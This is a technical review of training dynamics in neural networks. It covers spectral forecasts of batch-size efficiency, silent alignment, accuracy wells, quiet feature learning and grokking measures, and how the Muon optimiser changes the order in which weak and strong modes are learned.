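| VTE, BetterWin, SoftCap | starts strongly negative, then turns positive | a new component takes effect late |
| FP8Head, LSWA, AttnScale | peaks, then falls to about 0.5 | the change hardly affects the features measured |

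Together, these explanations account for a correlation that lasts, one that changes sign and one that fades. They would be more convincing if they could be used to predict a new version's group before training it.

The 20% mark is also awkward to use because, if a run stops when it reaches the target loss, the mark can't be located until the run has finished. A fixed number of tokens would avoid this, and Liu and colleagues used one when they compared layers.

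They also fitted the slope over ranks 10 to 40 and 40 to 90. In several of the versions whose correlation started out negative, the slope over ranks 10 to 40 began to predict the token count earlier than the slope over ranks 100 to 200 did. This order would be expected if strong modes settle before weak ones. The evidence is indirect, because a window groups modes by their current variance and doesn't follow any particular mode through training.

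Liu and colleagues measured the slope of the activation spectrum over ranks 200 to 400 in three families of 36-layer models after 0.21 billion tokens. The slope gave a clear forecast of training efficiency only in late layers, and the correlation was strongest in the last layer. In early and middle layers, the correlation was weak or inconsistent in sign. Massive activations dominate the middle layers of many language models, but their variance can't explain this result, because one huge eigenvalue leaves the slope over these ranks unchanged.

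### Families that start with the wrong sign

In VTE, BetterWin and SoftCap, the batch sizes whose activation spectra had the flattest tails at the very start of training tended to need the most tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to components that have little effect until the network has trained for a while.

VTE adds a separate table of token embeddings that feeds into the values (the content that attention passes from one position to another). The network has to learn this table before the table can shape the spectrum. BetterWin splits the table and also changes the attention windows and masks, so several parts have to settle. SoftCap limits the output scores with a bounded function such as 15·tanh(z/15), which turns a score of 3 into 2.96 and a score of 30 into 14.5, so it has little effect until scores become large.

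On this account, the early tail reflects the network before its new component has developed. Liu and colleagues compare the delay to the slow start of a mode in the two-layer Fourier model.

Later versions in the chain give two reasons to doubt that a late-developing component is enough to produce the wrong sign. SparseV and TruncRoPE, which follow BetterWin, still use a sparser form of value embeddings, but their correlations rise smoothly. FP8Head, LSWA and AttnScale inherit SoftCap's limit on the output scores, and Liu and colleagues don't list them among the delayed cases either. Sparser embeddings may develop sooner, but that wouldn't explain the versions after SoftCap.

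The account also doesn't explain why the correlation should be strongly negative rather than just weak. Without its new table, VTE is essentially FlexWin, which is one of the families with a smooth signal.

The most direct test would be to remove the delay by starting VTE with value embeddings copied from a finished run. If late learning of the embeddings causes the wrong sign, the negative phase should disappear. For SoftCap, the sign should change earlier with a tighter limit and later with a looser one. Several random starts at each batch size would also help, because the early slopes may be so close that their order is due to chance.

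### Comparisons between architectures

To compare architectures, Liu and colleagues look at a gradient spectrum and at the leading modes of the activation spectrum rather than its tail. For the gradient spectrum, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix in the last attention layer, separately for each of 512 held-out sequences, and take the singular values of the resulting table.

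A separate output matrix mainly changed the head of the activation spectrum. A fixed attention window mainly changed the gradient spectrum, while the final activations stayed much the same. Lower-precision arithmetic in the output layer mostly affected the speed of computation. These distinctions are useful as descriptions, but how concentrated the gradient spectrum is depends on which weight matrix one examines.

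*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in speech language models, cites the gradient measurements and uses gradient spectra to examine whether the update directions stabilise as a model recovers lost abilities. It doesn't test the tail forecast. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or direct critique of that forecast.

### How tuning affects the token counts

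The number of tokens a batch size needs depends partly on how well the experimenters tuned it. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, studied a setting of Adam called β₂, which controls how long the optimiser remembers past squared gradients. If β₂ stays fixed while the batch shrinks, the memory covers fewer tokens. To keep it constant, they use

new β₂ = (old β₂)^(new batch size / old batch size)

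For example, a β₂ of 0.95 with 8 sequences per batch becomes 0.994 with one. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which small batches had done worse than large ones, this correction removed the disadvantage. In a broader search with a 30-million-parameter model, every optimiser they tried, including Muon, did best with the smallest batch.

Liu and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, which may explain some of the extra tokens that their small batches needed. The effect could be modest, because Muon has no β₂ and Adam trained only the embeddings, the output layer and some control parameters in most of their runs. Their smallest batch is also not small by the standards of Marek and colleagues, since its one sequence of 65,536 tokens is as long as 128 sequences from the 30-million-parameter experiments.

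Correcting β₂ would nevertheless be a good test of the forecast, because it could change the token count without changing the batch size. If small batches then needed fewer tokens, flatter early tails would mean that the slope tracks efficiency, while tails that stayed steep would mean that it tracks batch size.

The token counts also depend on the optimiser. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon keeps converging well at batch sizes where AdamW, a common variant of Adam, becomes less efficient. A ranking of batch sizes found with one optimiser may therefore not hold for the other.

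Changing the batch size during training may work best in practice. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) started with small batches and then enlarged them. The final loss was slightly lower than with small batches throughout, and training took 43% fewer steps. A forecast that ranks constant batch sizes would be of limited use for such a schedule. Liu and colleagues suggest using the spectrum to adjust the batch size or learning rate as training proceeds, which would be harder than ranking constant batch sizes.

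### Loss, ability and the solvable model

Liu and colleagues use the early tail to forecast loss, but they leave open whether it also predicts how well a model answers questions or follows examples. This question is pressing because they found that runs with equal loss have different spectra, so two models at a loss of 3.2 may have learned different things.

The connection to the one-layer Fourier model is an analogy. The flat-tail theorem requires runs with matching heads, but nobody can check this condition in a language model because nobody knows its modes or their target strengths. The theorem also gives the time to learn a band of modes, whereas the experiments measure the time to reach a given loss. The model gives a reason the forecast might work, but the evidence that it does comes from the correlations.

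In an earlier workshop paper, *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, Liu, Paquette and Sous found that larger exponents went with better generalisation, so a flat spectrum isn't a sign of quality in general. The exponents also rose gradually across layers and during fine-tuning. These findings seem to contradict the later result, but both can be true because the forecast concerns a narrow range of weak modes early in pretraining and compares only batch sizes within one architecture. Judging whether an exponent is good or bad requires knowing the layer, range of ranks and stage of training at which it was measured.

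## Features that form while the loss stands still

A network can keep learning while its loss barely changes, as the two-layer Fourier model does while its weak wave grows. In networks that must first learn their features, accuracy can fall while training is going well, or stay at chance until shortly before the network solves the task.

### Directions before sizes

Silent alignment is the early phase in which a network's small random weights align with the right directions while the loss barely changes. Atanasov and colleagues named it in 2022. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) worked out its timing for whitened inputs, output weights that start at zero, and first-layer weights that start in random directions.

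Let ρ be a small number that sets the starting size, and sᵢ the strength of mode i. While the output is tiny, the part of it that links the input direction of mode j to the output direction of mode i soon grows roughly as

ρ·e^((sᵢ + sⱼ)t)

Parts with i = j belong to the task, and the others are errors in direction. Because ρ multiplies every part equally, it affects the output's size but not its direction. The strongest mode outgrows everything else, and the squared error in its direction shrinks as e^(−2(s₁ − s₂)t). The mode's size becomes noticeable only at about time ln(1/ρ)/(2s₁), when the loss begins to fall. The table lists these times for two modes of strength 1 and 0.5.

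| ρ | Squared direction error down by a factor of 100 | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.6 | 18.4 | 36.8 |

With ρ = 10⁻⁴ there is no separate silent phase, because the network aligns with the direction just as the loss starts to fall. With ρ = 10⁻¹⁶ the direction is settled a quarter of the way through the period before the loss falls. Simulations with 500 inputs matched the predicted curves for both the alignment and the loss.

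The phases also overlap when strengths are close. For strengths of 1 and 0.9, the same improvement in direction takes until time 23, and the network learns the strong mode before then, even with ρ = 10⁻⁸. In very large networks, neighbouring strengths can be so close that the guaranteed error falls only as 1/t. If there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, this particular initialization has no alignment phase because the directions are already right.

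In simulations of deeper linear networks with one output, Atanasov and colleagues saw that alignment still came before growth, but no longer on a separate timescale. Nobody has proved what happens in such networks in general. Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to still occur when the inputs are not whitened, because the input covariance drops out of the equations while the weights are tiny. With such inputs, the later order of learning may depend on the path that training takes.

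### The accuracy well

Turning towards the strongest direction can make a classifier worse. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained classifiers from very small weights and found that accuracy often rose quickly, dropped, and recovered much later. They divide this process into three stages.

1. **Organisation.** Averaged over random starts, the amount of a mode of strength s is proportional to sinh(2st), which is close to 2st at early times. The output is then a tiny copy of the whole target. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, whatever the size of the scores, so accuracy can be high while the loss has hardly moved.
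2. **Bottleneck.** The exponentials pull apart, and the strongest mode, or a few equally strong ones, dominates the output. That is often too little to tell all the classes apart, and accuracy falls. The loss has still hardly moved.
3. **Recruitment.** The strong modes reach their targets and stop growing, the weaker ones catch up, and accuracy recovers as the loss falls.

A small example shows why the starting weights must be so small. Take three separate inputs, two in class A and one in class B. The mode for class A has strength √2 and the mode for class B has strength 1. On average, the class B input gets no score for class A, but random overlaps among the hidden units produce some interference. In a network with H hidden units, the formula for the growth of misdirected parts gives a typical ratio of interference to correct score of

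e^((√2 − 1)t) / √H

With 100 hidden units, the ratio reaches 1 at time 5.6. By then the class A mode has grown by a factor of about seven million, so it must have started well below 10⁻⁷ for the output to still be tiny. If it starts at 10⁻⁴, it reaches its target at about time 3.4. The ratio is then 0.4, and the network probably still classifies the third input correctly.

Gusev and colleagues proved an extreme version for a two-layer linear network that learns a random map, in which each of p inputs goes to one of p outputs chosen at random. An output that receives n inputs has strength √n, so the strengths are uneven. In the limit of large p, accuracy rises to 100% during training, falls to 0, and then returns to 100%, provided that the number of hidden units exceeds about 63% of p. The proof shrinks the starting weights to zero before letting p grow, so a real run only approximates these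 values.

If the map is a permutation, every mode has strength 1, so none can pull ahead. It has been proved that accuracy in a large two-layer network then never falls. A one-layer network cannot have a deep well, because its accuracy can drop by no more than the final classifier's error rate. With three or more layers and one strongest mode, accuracy has been proved to rise and then fall with a probability that approaches 1 for three layers and is at least one half for more. It has not been proved that accuracy recovers when training begins from a random start. In experiments, a three-layer network also developed a well on a permutation, which the theory does not explain.

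The well also appeared in both training and test accuracy in ReLU networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It was deeper in wider networks and shallower with Adam. Accuracy usually reached its low point at about the time the loss began to fall. In a ReLU network on MNIST, fewer hidden units contributed to the scores at that point, and the network predicted fewer of the ten classes. Both numbers then rose again, as they should if the recruitment account is right, but this doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in nonlinear networks.

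Some narrow networks classified a random map more accurately at the top of the early rise than at any later point, because they had too few hidden units to fit every mode. Early stopping based on the loss would also miss this peak.

### Quiet features in Transformers

Researchers can look inside a Transformer for the intermediate results that a task requires. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and multiplication, breadth-first search (visiting the points of a network in order of distance) and finding the run of numbers with the largest sum. They trained many models with increasing amounts of computation. In six of the tasks, the best loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of computation and then dropped steeply. When they fixed the model size and varied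 only the data, the other graph tasks also showed these two phases.

In binary addition, each digit of the answer depends on three bits, the two input bits and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With only two of these bits, a model can do little better than chance, so it can learn to compute the carry without any visible change in its loss.

To find such features, the experimenters trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the model's internal activity, on 10,000 held-out examples and tested them on 1,000 more. They also ran the same procedure on a model with random weights to measure how much a probe can extract from a model that has learned nothing. Before the loss dropped, the probes beat this baseline for the carry in addition and multiplication, the queue of points still to explore in breadth-first search, and the sign of the previous number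 in the largest-sum task. This held both across separately trained models and at successive checkpoints of a single run.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used it, the team shifted the activity along the probe's direction until the probe was undecided between the two answers, then measured the loss again.

| Task and feature | Loss of the intact model | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
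|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.031 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| Largest sum, sign of previous number | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Removing another feature, the next bit of the first number, changed nothing in 16-bit addition, but in 32-bit addition it raised the loss to 0.79, which is worse than guessing every digit.

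These tests show that models that have largely solved the task use the features, but not that the early version of a feature was necessary for the later drop in loss. Many quiet features again became harder to read in the models with the most computation, perhaps because those models had switched to another representation. Blocking a feature while it forms, as Honarvar did with the leading update modes of small Transformers, would directly test its role in learning. Features also did not always appear in the order the standard algorithm needs them, so a known algorithm is an imperfect guide to what a network will learn next.

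### Grokking and its first progress measures

Naidu and colleagues trained their models on each example at most once, so there were no repeated examples to memorise. Grokking is a different kind of delay, in which a network fits its training data, performs at chance on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Power and colleagues described it in 2022.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues analysed a small Transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it relied on waves of a few key frequencies. They then calculated two measures over the course of its training. The restricted loss uses only the part of the output that consists of these waves, so it falls when that part begins to give correct answers. The excluded loss removes the same part to measure how much the network still depends on memorised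 examples. Both measures showed that the solution was forming while the training loss was nearly flat, before the abrupt improvement. However, both rely on the key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network.

### Fourier features under a flat training loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a measure that doesn't require choosing frequencies. This measure, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the hidden layer's variance that depends only on the sum a + b, at any frequency. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 31, using 768 of the 961 pairs. They used development runs to choose the settings and the window of training to examine, then fixed both before drawing 20 new random starts and data splits.

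| Quantity, across 20 runs | At update 4,500 | At update 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0% | 92–98% |
| Fourier fraction | about 0.02 | about 0.12 |

Within this window the training loss stayed around 1.5, varying by less than 8%. At that loss, the network typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 22%, which is enough for a correct prediction if none of the other 30 answers gets as much. Once every training pair is right, the loss reflects only confidence, which can stay level while the features change. A Fourier fraction of 0.12 is still modest, compared with about 0.03 for a random pattern and 0.4 for an ideal network with squaring units.

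Held-out accuracy rose during the same window, so plotting it would have revealed the learning, but not how far the features were ahead of the network's own predictions. At regular intervals, the experimenters fitted a new output layer to the frozen features, using only the training pairs. In every run, this layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs by update 6,500, over 3,000 updates before the network did.

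The flat loss depended on the training method. The hidden weights were trained with polar updates, an idealised form of Muon's updates, which do not get shorter as the gradient shrinks. When the updates followed the ordinary gradient direction at a fixed step length, deeper networks also generalised, but their loss kept falling as they did.

### A parity task with almost no warning

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, applied the same kind of measure to another task and found almost no early signal. Their network had to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity (both even or both odd). Laid out on a 48 × 48 grid, the correct answers form a checkerboard. The restricted loss keeps only the checkerboard part of the output. In the four runs they examined, after a plateau of thousands of epochs (passes through the training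 data), it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. The checkerboard's share of the activity in the last hidden layer also stayed near zero until then.

The network's response to changes in weight decay shifted before it generalised. At many points on the plateau, researchers copied the network, raised or lowered the copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored the old value and continued training. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect on when the copy generalised. Later, copies given more weight decay reliably generalised sooner. This pattern was present roughly 4,000 epochs before the unperturbed network reached 90% accuracy.

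The ordering shows that the course of training had settled, but not that useful features had formed. Late changes also left the copies closer to the original network's eventual solution, in the sense that the straight path between the two sets of weights no longer crossed a region of high test loss. The measure is useless for monitoring a run, because each measurement requires training a copy until it generalises.

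The two studies differ in task, architecture, optimiser and choice of runs, so no single difference explains the contrast, though three seem important.

Modular addition has many frequencies, each of which improves the answer a little, whereas the parity rule depends entirely on a single pattern, the checkerboard. If that pattern grows in proportion to its size, most of its growth will be too small to see on a linear plot. For example, a logistic curve that takes 500 epochs to rise from 10% to 90% of its target is at only 0.015% when it is 1,000 epochs away from the halfway point. Plotting the checkerboard's share on a logarithmic scale would show whether it had been growing all along.

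The measures also differ in what they detect. The checkerboard is the final answer, while the quiet features of Naidu and colleagues are intermediate results. Here, the corresponding intermediate results are the parities of the two numbers, which have their own Fourier waves. Those waves could form earlier without affecting the checkerboard.

The plateaus differ in which measures stayed flat. In the modular addition experiment, the training loss was flat while test accuracy rose. On the parity task, test accuracy was flat too. Requiring both to be flat is a much stricter condition for calling progress hidden.

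### Measures that do not use the solution

One way to avoid choosing a pattern is to measure only whether examples with different labels are becoming easier to separate. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) project a network's last hidden layer onto random directions and find the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means better-organised features.

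They applied this to modular addition, combining permutations of five objects, and a parity task in which three of 40 bits determine the answer. The number fell gradually in all three. Before test accuracy began to jump, it had already completed roughly 20% to 80% of its total drop on training examples and 5% to 50% on test examples. The features were therefore improving during the delay, although progress on unseen examples was small at the low end of the range.

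A late jump in accuracy does not prove that useful features were building up beforehand. An earlier study had produced such a jump on MNIST by multiplying the starting weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 images. With the same method, Chou and colleagues found that the features got worse during the first part of that run. The classes became harder to separate, and a newly fitted linear classifier lost accuracy. With standard training, both the deterioration and the delay disappeared.

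### When the measure comes after the answer

A measure defined using the finished network can show steady progress even if there was none. Suppose the strengths of the 56 frequencies available for addition modulo 113 wandered at random from zero. If a researcher picked the frequencies that ended up strongest and traced them back, they would appear to have risen steadily, because a frequency that finished at strength x after time T would on average have been at x·t/T at time t. Measures based on principal components taken from a trained image network have the same problem, since the components are also chosen using the end result.

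The restricted loss is less vulnerable, because random drift would not produce correct answers on held-out pairs. Its lead over the test loss may still depend on which frequencies it keeps. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give an example from a one-block Transformer trained on addition modulo 113. A new output layer fitted to all the features reached 50% accuracy later than the network in every run, by a median of 1,200 updates. When they restricted the layer to the eight frequencies with the most energy on the training data, it reached 50% before the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. The same runs could therefore support either conclusion about whether the features came first. Choosing the frequencies from training data alone is fairer than choosing them from the finished solution, but it is still a choice, and researchers have to make it before seeing the result.

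The choice of window matters just as much. Of 160 runs of deeper networks on addition modulo 47 and 61, 155 met a looser criterion, for which the researchers chose the window after each run had finished. Only nine met the stricter criterion they had set for their main experiment. The looser criterion did not require a flat loss or perfect training accuracy, so the 155 runs are evidence that features improve without a falling loss, but not that they improve on a plateau.

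A fair test would fix the measure, the window and the size of change that counts, and then apply them to new random starts. It would report the lead over the test loss as a share of the plateau, since a lead of 50 epochs in a plateau of several thousand is very different from a lead of half the plateau. It also needs comparisons in which the measure should not rise, such as networks that never generalise or, for modular addition, the share of variance that depends on the difference a − b instead of the sum. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on the parity task, of which 177 reached 95% test accuracy, and they analysed 30 with a long plateau and a sharp rise. Testing a proposed signal on the 823 networks that did not reach 95% would show whether it predicts success or merely accompanies long training.

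Even a signal that passes these checks might be a by-product of learning. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the feature during the plateau and, in a control run, removing an equally large but irrelevant pattern. If the feature is part of the solution the network is learning, only suppressing the feature should delay generalisation.

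## Optimisers that change the order: the case of Muon

Under gradient descent, a mode with a large gradient moves faster than a mode with a small one. An optimiser that rescales the gradient before each step can therefore change the order in which a network learns. Muon rescales the gradient to have the same size in every singular direction. Developers have adopted it mainly for its speed, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* lists DeepSeek-V4 among the language models trained with it.

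### Equal steps for every mode

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It first adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, called the momentum. If the singular value decomposition of the momentum is USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and moves the weights by −η·UVᵀ. The matrix UVᵀ is called the polar factor of the momentum. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has singular values 3 and 1, and its polar factor has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). An exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the polar factor with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iterations.

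Most of the theory leaves out momentum and uses the exact polar factor. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, derived how the modes of a linear network grow under this simplified rule. In the aligned two-layer network with whitened inputs, a mode of strength s has gradients of sizes b(s − ab) and a(s − ab), where a and b are the lengths of its weights. Because the modes are perpendicular, these sizes are also the singular values of the two gradient matrices. The polar factor replaces them with 1, so

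da/dt = 1 and db/dt = 1, as long as ab < s

If both lengths start at almost zero, then a = b = t, and the learned amount of the mode is

u(t) = min(t², s)

A mode of strength s finishes at time √s, so weak modes finish first. The table compares strengths 1 and 0.1, with gradient flow starting at 0.001. The two methods measure time in different units, so times can be compared only within a row.

| | Strength 1 | Strength 0.1 |
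|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, half of target | 3.45 | 23 |
| Gradient flow, 90% of target | 4.55 | 34 |
| Polar updates, half of target | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Polar updates, full target | 1 | 0.32 |

When the weak mode reaches its target under polar updates, the strong mode is at 10% of its own target and the loss has fallen by 20%. Under gradient flow, the loss has already fallen by 99% when the weak mode is at about 3% of its target. In both cases, the loss is a poor guide to how well the weak modes have been learned.

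The long wait also disappears, because a mode's speed no longer depends on its size. Starting the weak mode at one millionth instead of one thousandth delays its finish only from time 0.28 to 0.32, whereas under gradient flow the same change delays its halfway point from time 23 to 58. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, the effective rank of the activations stays at 3 until the weakest mode finishes, then declines to 2.6. Under gradient flow, it drops to 1.2 early in training.

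Under Muon, adding layers brings the finishing times of strong and weak modes closer together, the opposite of its effect under gradient flow. Vasudeva and colleagues found that in a network with L layers, a mode of strength s finishes at time s^(1/L). For strengths 1 and 0.1, the strong mode takes 10 times as long as the weak one with one layer, 3.2 times with two and 1.8 times with four.

Under Muon, the mode that needs the smallest weight finishes first. Whitening makes each mode's required weight equal to its strength, so the weakest mode finishes first. Without whitening, the weakest mode may not need the smallest weight. In one simulation by Vasudeva and colleagues, three classes made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and their required weights were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62, respectively. A one-layer network therefore finishes the rarest class first, but only slightly ahead of the others.

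Linear attention is an exception. There, a component with variance λ needs a weight of about 1/λ when the input contains many examples. This weight is the product of three factors, each of which grows at speed 1 under Muon, so the component finishes at time λ^(−1/3), as *To Use or not to Use Muon* proves for an aligned start. The strong components still finish first, but halving the variance lengthens the time by only 26%, whereas under gradient flow it makes a head take at least four times as long to become active.

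### What happens without the idealisations

The derivation assumes that the weights start aligned with the modes. Silent alignment is a weak justification for this assumption under polar updates, which remove the differences in growth that cause the alignment. Even so, in simulations of the two-layer linear network from small random weights, the modes closely followed the predicted curves.

It also assumes that a finished mode has a gradient of exactly zero. With finite steps a small error remains, and the polar factor turns it into a full-sized step. In the same simulations, finished modes kept oscillating around their targets, and adding momentum did not stop the oscillation.

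Noise is a more serious problem. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) shows that when random variation between batches dominates a small gradient, the average update is proportional to the true gradient, as in gradient descent. The simplest case is a matrix with a single entry, whose polar factor is its sign. If the true gradient is g and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average sign is about 0.8g/σ when g is small compared with σ. Gradients of 0.1σ and 0.01σ then produce average steps of about 0.08 and 0.008.

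Modes therefore move at equal speed only if their gradients stand out from the noise. Among modes whose gradients do not, those with larger gradients again move faster. By reducing the noise, larger batches should allow weaker modes to move as fast as strong ones, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding of greater sensitivity to batch size under Muon.

### Tasks with a shared structure

Learning the strongest mode first can lead a network to a solution that many parts of the task share. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests this with a linear network that has seven input sources and seven outputs, all connected through one hidden layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and every output has to produce the same vector for the same number. The training data cover only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output.

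Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch, produced a network that was right on all 49 combinations. The network trained with polar updates fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, as many dimensions as the task needs, while the polar-trained network's effective rank was much higher. The proposed explanation is that when several combinations use the same hidden direction, their gradients add up, so the shared solution grows fastest, but using the polar factor removes this advantage.

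A second experiment used a small Transformer with two attention layers. It learned to continue sequences around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. The result was the same with three or four heads per layer.

SGD lost this advantage when the researchers switched to the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added feed-forward layers, because neither optimiser then learned the missing step. Standard language models have all three, so the experiment is weak evidence that Muon harms their learning. Adam also failed on the original version. It did better when the researchers let the heads, and the units within them, start learning one after another, although success depended on the learning rate. This supports the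 idea that the order of learning matters. Introducing the training sequences gradually did not help Muon.

### Features that form before the loss drops

Polar updates can also separate feature learning from the loss. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026), a one-hidden-layer ReLU student network is trained to match a teacher whose output depends on only a few directions of its input. To see which directions the student uses, Kumar averages the matrix ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over inputs, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the student's output with respect to its input. The leading eigenvectors of the averaged matrix are the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

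Kumar proved that these eigenvectors can span exactly the teacher's directions while the loss is still within 1% of its starting value. The loss later falls by at least 3% of the target's variance. The proof requires

- an infinitely wide student and Gaussian inputs
- a loss computed over the whole input distribution, with no sampling noise
- many more input dimensions than teacher directions
- small, fixed output weights, with only the hidden weights and an output constant adjusting
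- the exact polar factor and no momentum.

The delay comes from the small output weights, which shrink both the network's output and the gradient of the hidden weights. The polar factor restores the gradient to full size, so the hidden weights turn towards the teacher's directions at normal speed while the output stays tiny. In the theorem, halving the output weights roughly doubles the time by which the loss is guaranteed to have dropped, but doesn't change when the features form.

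Finite networks showed a different kind of plateau. Because polar steps do not shrink near a minimum, the loss bounced between two levels for thousands of steps, and its average stayed flat or rose. In 29 of the 33 teachers and settings Kumar tried, the teacher direction that the student captured least well was still improving in the second half of training. That direction remained poorly captured in the three ReLU settings with 16 or more teacher directions. In the six clearest cases, keeping only the student's leading directions and refitting the output weights gave a loss 5 to 11 times lower, so the student's features were useful.

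The plateau in modular addition that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan reported also arose under polar updates, but neither result applies directly to Muon as developers use it. In deeper students, momentum and the usual Newton–Schulz approximation both disrupted the pattern in which features improve while the loss stays flat. They had less effect on the one-hidden-layer plateau with small output weights.

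### Rare words and rare facts

In language, weak modes often correspond to rare items. The frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large part of a text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and divided the words into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all ten.

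A simple model explains the gap. Suppose each class k has its own weight wₖ and the loss ½wₖ², and the total loss weights each class by its frequency πₖ. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate α,

wₖ(t) = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ·wₖ(0)

Training becomes unstable if the learning rate goes far above 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common class. At a learning rate of 1/π₁, a class 1,000 times rarer than the most common one takes 693 steps to get halfway. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it learns every class at the same speed, regardless of frequency.

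Kunstner and colleagues tested whether class imbalance causes the gap by creating an imbalanced image dataset. They added about 10,000 classes with five images each to the ten classes of MNIST, so that half of the data came from rare classes. Adam learned both halves, but gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. This was true even when gradient descent used the full dataset at every step, so sampling noise is not needed to produce the gap. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

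Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached near-perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rarest people, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned fastest and most evenly.

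Wang and colleagues also trained models of the same size on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. Muon's benefit came mostly from the matrices that researchers believe store facts. These are the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention, which determine what information attention passes on.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
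|---|---|
| none | 3.92 |
| query and key (where attention looks) | 3.89 |
| value and output | 3.76 |
| value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| all attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.57 |

Their theory of a one-layer memory suggests why Adam learns facts less evenly than Muon. Adam treats each weight separately, so it learns facts at similar speeds when they use different weights, but it can learn some much more slowly than others when they share weights. Muon works with singular directions, so it learns facts at similar speeds even when they share weights, as long as their representations are perpendicular.

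Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed the same condition in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* and proved that gradient descent reduces the loss on a fact of frequency p to about 1/(pt) after time t. A fact that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under simplified Muon, the loss on every fact falls exponentially at the same rate.

Perpendicular representations limit a memory to as many facts as it has dimensions. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, removed this limit and calculated how many facts a single step can store. For 1,000 dimensions and frequencies that fall as k^(−1.5), their formulas give about 10 facts for SGD and 10,000 for Muon, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But Muon needs a batch of about a million examples to store that many. With 1,000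 examples it stores about 100, because a fact that is missing from the batch has no gradient to amplify. Muon's advantage is also limited to early training. In a simplified model of later steps, both methods approach the maximum at the same rate once SGD has stored as many facts as there are dimensions.

### When it helps to learn weak modes early

Learning weak modes early helps if they contain information that is useful on new data, but it can hurt if the strong modes are more reliable. Vasudeva and colleagues provide good evidence for the benefit. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. Colour dominated the strong components, and the digit's shape was in weaker ones. Muon, normalised gradient descent with momentum and sign descent with momentum all did well on images with the usual colours. Muon did better than the other two when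 the colours were wrong, especially early in training.

Muon's advantage over Adam was less consistent. A small Transformer trained on children's stories learned both rare and common words faster with Muon. On the hardest groups of examples, the two optimisers did about equally well at recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, and Adam did better at judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

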